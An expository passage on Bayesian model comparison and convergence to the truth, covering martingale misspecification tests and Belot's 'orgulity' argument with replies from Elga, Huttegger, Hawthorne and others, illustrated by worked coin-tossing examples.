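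Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, try to avoid extreme posterior probabilities by resampling the data many times with replacement and averaging the posteriors. In the tied coin example, nearly every resampled data set strongly favours one model, but which one varies between resamples. With many tosses, the averaged posterior probability of each model is therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1 across data sets. It exceeds 0.99 for one of the models in about 2 per cent of data sets, whereas the ordinary posterior does so in nearly all of them. When one of the models is true, the averaged posterior favours it slightly less strongly than the ordinary posterior does.

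Choi and colleagues treat each observation's log probability under each model as a data point, and estimate the difference between the models' averages with a margin of error. For the 51 per cent coin, the 95 per cent margin shrinks to the size of the true difference only after about 9,600 tosses. This is a much better guide to how much data the comparison needs than the 852 tosses it takes to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. Their method also lets the user choose the simplest model whose divergence is within a set tolerance of the best model's.

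### Testing each model against the data

Each model's average log loss equals its divergence from the truth plus a constant that depends only on the truth. The constant cancels in any comparison, so neither the Bayes factor nor the estimates of Choi and colleagues can show that both models are bad. Suppose 1,000 tosses give 510 heads. The Bayes factor favours the 0.6 model by about 3,300 to 1. But that model predicts 600 heads with a standard deviation of 15.5, so the result is 5.8 standard deviations too low for it, and 7.1 too high for the 0.4 model.

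To detect this, the learner has to test each model separately. Ng and Ciletti, in *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, do so by betting against a model's predictions as the data arrive. For each observation:

1. Arrange the possible outcomes from least to most probable under the model, and give each a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability.
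2. Draw a number u at random from the stretch that belongs to the actual outcome.
3. Multiply the bettor's capital, which starts at 1, by f(u), where f is a nonnegative function whose average over the interval is 1.

If the model is right, the values of u are uniform and independent, so the capital is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, it ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5 per cent. (Equally probable outcomes need a fixed order. Ng and Ciletti's printed formula omits this, and for a fair-coin model it would put every u below one half.)

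For the 0.4 model, heads corresponds to values of u from 0 to 0.4 and tails to the rest. With a fair coin, half the values of u fall below 0.4, so a bet on small values can make money. Ng and Ciletti's betting function f(u) = κu^(κ−1), with κ = 0.87, pays more than 1 when u is below 0.34. The capital then grows by 0.0106 nats per toss on average and reaches 20 after roughly 300 tosses. The same bet works equally well against the 0.6 model, where tails corresponds to the shorter interval. If either model were true, the chance of ever rejecting both would be at most 5 per cent, because that would require rejecting the true one.

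The method works for any model that gives probabilities for the next observation, but each bet detects only certain faults. Ng and Ciletti tested a predictor that uses only the last three bits on a repeating 12-bit pattern. The bet on small or large values of u missed the fault because it does not depend on their order. Bets on a correlation between values 4 to 11 steps apart also missed it, but adding a bet on values 12 steps apart revealed it. When the pattern was reversed after 200 steps, the bet on small or large values detected the change, but the correlation bet did not detect it reliably.

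A user who doesn't know what fault to expect can divide the capital among many bets, and the 5 per cent limit still holds. Ng and Ciletti also trained a neural network to place the bets. In most of 20 runs, it found a rule linking bits up to 17 steps apart, but only after more than 1,000 steps.

Biologists more often simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* detects a misspecified tree model for horseflies this way, even though all the parameter estimates had passed a calibration test. Yang and Zhu point to Cox's likelihood ratio test as another option, which takes each model in turn as the null hypothesis. The test should reject all three trees in their star-tree example, but biologists rarely use it because there are many possible trees and each test needs heavy simulation.

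With enough data, a suitable bet will reject even a model whose errors are too small to matter. The growth rate of the capital gives a lower bound on the model's error, because in the long run it can't exceed the model's divergence from the truth. For the coin, the bet with κ = 0.87 grows at about half that limit, which shows that each model is wrong by at least 0.0106 nats per toss. If the capital doesn't grow, the model may still be wrong in a way that none of the bets can detect.

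## What a guarantee of eventual convergence justifies

Suppose that before the first toss, a learner gives the bent coin a probability of 0.3 and the fair coin 0.7. It can then forecast that its posterior probability for the bent coin has a 0.3 chance of converging to 1 and a 0.7 chance of converging to 0. This forecast differs from the convergence theorem, under which the posterior converges to 1 with probability one if the coin is in fact bent, whatever positive prior the learner started with.

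### The learner's forecast about itself

Under the learner's own mixed beliefs, the posterior is a martingale, so its mean stays at 0.3 however many tosses the learner plans to see. The two coins differ, so the posterior can only converge to 0 or 1. A quantity that ends at 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.3 ends at 1 with probability 0.3. (The mean of the Bayes factor was lost in the limit, but a posterior can't exceed 1, so here the limit keeps the mean.)

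QuantEcon checks this by simulating 10,000 runs of 500 observations each, with two overlapping distributions in place of the coins. With a prior of 0.3, the posterior reached 1 in 29.9 per cent of the runs and 0 in the rest. With a prior of 0.8, it reached 1 in 80.4 per cent.

The simulation draws each observation from the learner's current mixed beliefs, which amounts to picking the true model at random, with the learner's prior as the probabilities. These figures therefore reflect the prior, not how often the learner finds the truth. The second model is the true one in the 70 per cent of runs that end at 0. If the first model had produced all 10,000 runs, nearly all of them would have ended at 1.

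### Does the theorem only report self-confidence?

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, describes a common objection to Bayesian theory, that it doesn't connect what people infer with what is the case. Bayesians reply that in the long run everyone will agree on the truth, and they cite a theorem by Savage. It concerns the probability, before any data, that the true model's posterior will exceed some level a below 1:

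Σ prior(i) × Pr( posterior of model i exceeds a, if i is true ).

As the number of observations grows, this sum goes to 1. For the two coins, with 100 tosses and a = ½, the sum is 0.3 × 0.9948 + 0.7 × 0.9967 ≈ 0.996.

The weights in the sum are the learner's own prior probabilities. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) cites Glymour and John Earman among the philosophers who have played down such theorems for this reason. On their view, the theorems guarantee only that a Bayesian learner assigns probability zero to its own opinions failing to converge, not that they will converge.

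The objection has little force when there are only two models. The learner's overall probability of success is a weighted average of its probabilities of success under each model. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, that average can equal 1 only if both probabilities equal 1. A learner that is certain of success must therefore succeed with probability 1 under each model, and the same holds for any weights as long as neither is zero.

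This step fails with a continuum of hypotheses, because the learner can give probability zero to a large set of hypotheses on which it would go wrong. Belot describes results that David Freedman published in 1963. If each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, a learner finds the true probabilities whenever its prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of them. This condition is not enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For any two hypotheses, Freedman could construct a prior that gives weight to every neighbourhood of the first but leads the learner to the second when the first is true, even though this learner is as certain as any other that it will find the truth.

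In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawthorne responds to such critics with his theorem for a fixed number of observations. The theorem uses no prior probabilities and bounds the chance of failure after a finite number of experiments. The learner can even revise its prior odds along the way, for reasons unrelated to the data, provided that it doesn't lower the true model's prior too fast. The bent coin's Bayes factor, for example, halves about every 5.3 tosses in the long run. Halving the true model's prior odds every five tosses would therefore more than cancel the evidence, but a learner that halved them every ten tosses would still converge.

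Hawthorne's reply shows that convergence is more than the learner's opinion of itself. It doesn't settle which model to believe, because the theorem's probability is calculated by assuming that one of the models is true. If the bent-coin model is true, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 tosses, and if the fair-coin model is true, its chance is 99.7 per cent. Before the data arrive, the learner can therefore conclude that if one of the two models is true, the comparison will very probably pick it out.

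Both models may be false. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the fair-coin model is ahead after 100 tosses in about 76 per cent of runs, a figure that neither model predicts. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* makes the general point that the standard convergence results apply to Bayesian learners only if the assumptions built into the prior are valid, and that the standard account does not let the learner change those assumptions later.

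### Belot's argument

Belot objects that a Bayesian learner must be certain it will converge. It must give probability zero to the data sequences on which it fails, even when these are, in a sense other than probability, nearly all of the sequences.

That other sense comes from topology. A set of infinite sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended to a longer one that no sequence in the set begins with. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Topologists regard meagre sets as negligible, and Belot calls a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

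For the two coins, failure is typical in this sense. Let Aₘ be the set of sequences on which the Bayes factor stays at or below 1 from toss m onward. Each tail doubles the Bayes factor, so any finite record can be extended with enough tails to push it above 1 at some toss after m. No sequence in Aₘ begins with the extended record, so Aₘ is nowhere dense. The learner succeeds only on sequences where the Bayes factor goes to zero, and each of these belongs to Aₘ for some m. The set of these sequences is therefore contained in a countable union of nowhere dense sets, which makes it meagre.

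A short run of tails can reverse even strong evidence for the bent coin. Fifteen in a row would outweigh the record of 72 heads in 100 tosses, which favoured the bent coin by nearly 18,000 to 1. Long runs of heads move the ratio the other way. On a typical sequence, the ratio therefore passes every threshold in both directions infinitely often, and the learner never settles. Both models give the set of these sequences probability zero.

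Belot nevertheless counts finding a coin's bias among the easy problems, because the learner fails with probability zero whatever the true bias is. Belot's argument concerns questions about the sequence itself, such as whether a string of digits, revealed one at a time, is periodic, which no finite record can settle. Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, after every record, some continuation would raise the probability of "yes" to at least one half and another would lower it below one half. Someone who knew the learner's prior could then keep choosing digits that move the probability back and forth across one half forever. Belot proves that, for every open-minded learner, typical sequences also make the probability do this.

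Changing the prior doesn't help much. The learner can choose a new prior that gives some probability to each of countably many sequences on which the old one failed, but the new prior will fail on infinitely many others. Non-Bayesian methods face the same difficulty, but their users, unlike Bayesians, can admit that the methods may fail. Belot therefore concludes that Bayesianism makes "a certain sort of arrogance" compulsory.

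### How much does topology matter?

Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that the sequences on which the share of heads tends to one half also form a meagre set. Anyone who treated "typical" as "likely" would have to expect a fair coin's share of heads never to settle down, so we should hesitate before equating the two. Zaffora Blando also quotes a reply in which Huttegger argues that topology deals with closeness and limits while probability deals with rational belief, so there is no reason to expect a general principle connecting them in the way Belot needs.

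For a coin with a known law of chance, this reply seems right. It is less convincing for the digits, where the failures have probability zero only under the learner's own prior, so the learner's certainty that it will converge might seem arbitrary. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) answers this objection for certain classes of computable problems by showing that convergence holds on exactly the sequences that are random by definitions from the theory of computation. The failures for the bent coin aren't arbitrary either. On every one of them, the share of heads keeps returning to about 63 per cent or less, so it never settles at 75 per cent.

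Zaffora Blando also works out which kinds of question give rise to the conflict. When a finite record can settle a question, such as whether the first hundred patients all recovered, a learner whose prior excludes no finite record succeeds on every sequence. Sufficiently complex kinds of question always include some on which success is not typical.

### Making room for doubt

Elga (2015) replies in *Bayesian humility* that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity. Countable additivity is the rule that, for an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. A learner who accepts this rule only for finitely many events can coherently doubt that it will converge.

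For example, suppose a machine produces tails until its first head. Under model A, it tosses a fair coin, so the first head comes at toss n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Under model B, a head is certain to come eventually, but the probability that it first comes at any particular toss is zero. Countable additivity rules out model B, because the zeros would have to add up to 1. A learner that doesn't assume countable additivity can give each model a probability of one half. Whenever the first head comes, its position had a positive probability under A and zero probability under B, so the learner becomes certain of A. This happens even if B is true, so the learner starts out giving a probability of one half to becoming certain of the false model.

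The example also shows that, without countable additivity, finite bounds don't establish that the learner settles on the true model. This limits Hawthorne's reply that his theorem doesn't need countable additivity. If B is true, the first n tosses are all tails with probability one for any fixed n, and the ratio of A to B is then 2⁻ⁿ, so every bound for a fixed number of tosses holds. But the head does eventually come, and the ratio then becomes infinite. Ville's inequality over an unlimited number of tosses fails here too.

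*Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, by Nielsen and Stewart, extends Elga's reply. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that both versions support beliefs that converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, and denies that such beliefs are modest. The machine example supports this objection, because the learner knows in advance that it will become certain of A whichever model is true, so it would have no reason to trust that certainty when it came.

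A learner without countable additivity can doubt that it will converge, but doesn't have to. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, show that some such learners still converge almost surely on every question. With countable additivity, almost sure convergence implies the stronger property of almost-uniform convergence, which means convergence at a common speed outside a set of sequences with as small a probability as we like. For learners without countable additivity, Nielsen (2021) gave two conditions as necessary and sufficient for almost-uniform convergence. Khan and colleagues refute this theorem by proving that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a proof that relies on their sufficiency needs repair.

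A simpler reply keeps countable additivity and changes what the learner claims. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that Belot's concerns largely disappear if we apply convergence to a large but finite number of observations. The learner with a prior of 0.3 is certain of success only in the limit. It gives itself a 0.4 per cent chance of favouring the wrong coin after 100 tosses, and the chance is above zero for any finite number of tosses. This seems the better reply for anyone who has to act on the result, since they must act after finitely many observations.

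### When "eventually" is too late

A finite number of observations can still be far too large. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.501 and the false model puts it at 0.5. Each toss provides about 0.000002 nats of evidence on average, so the learner needs about 2.3 million tosses on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. At one toss per second, this takes almost 27 days. If the gap were 0.0001 instead of 0.001, it would take a hundred times as long, more than seven years.

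After 10,000 tosses, the learner still does little better than guessing, with the false model ahead in about 46 per cent of runs. Even after 2.3 million tosses, the false model is ahead in about 6 per cent. It takes about 9.2 million tosses for the square-root bound to guarantee a 99 per cent chance that the learner has settled, compared with 133 for the bent coin.

How much this delay matters depends on what the model is for. In bets at even odds, the bias is worth only 0.2 per cent of each stake, so a casual gambler who wrongly believes the coin is fair gives up very little, but a casino that takes millions of such bets could lose a great deal.

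Hawthorne's finite bounds are a good answer to this complaint when both models are fully specified, because the learner can calculate in advance how many tosses it needs. But no number of tosses is enough for every pair of coins, since there is always a pair with closer biases that takes longer to tell apart. If the true bias is unknown and may be arbitrarily close to one half, the learner can be sure that it will converge but can't set a number of tosses by which to expect it.

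### Settling without knowing it

A learner that has settled on the true model can't tell that it has, because its last switch looks like any other. It can't become certain by waiting, either. With the two coins, any finite record that would lead it to announce "bent" could also come from a fair coin. A rule that guarantees no false announcements therefore can't announce any result.

The learner can limit the risk instead, for example by waiting until the Bayes factor falls to 1/100 before announcing a result. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false announcement is then at most 1 per cent, as long as one of the two models is true.

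Before the data arrive, the guarantee of convergence is a reason to choose this method. The guarantee is the same for a learner whose ratio is 0.9 as for one whose ratio is 0.0001, although the second has far better grounds for believing the coin is bent. Hawthorne writes that "convergence theorems become moot" once an experiment is over, and that only the actual ratio then matters.
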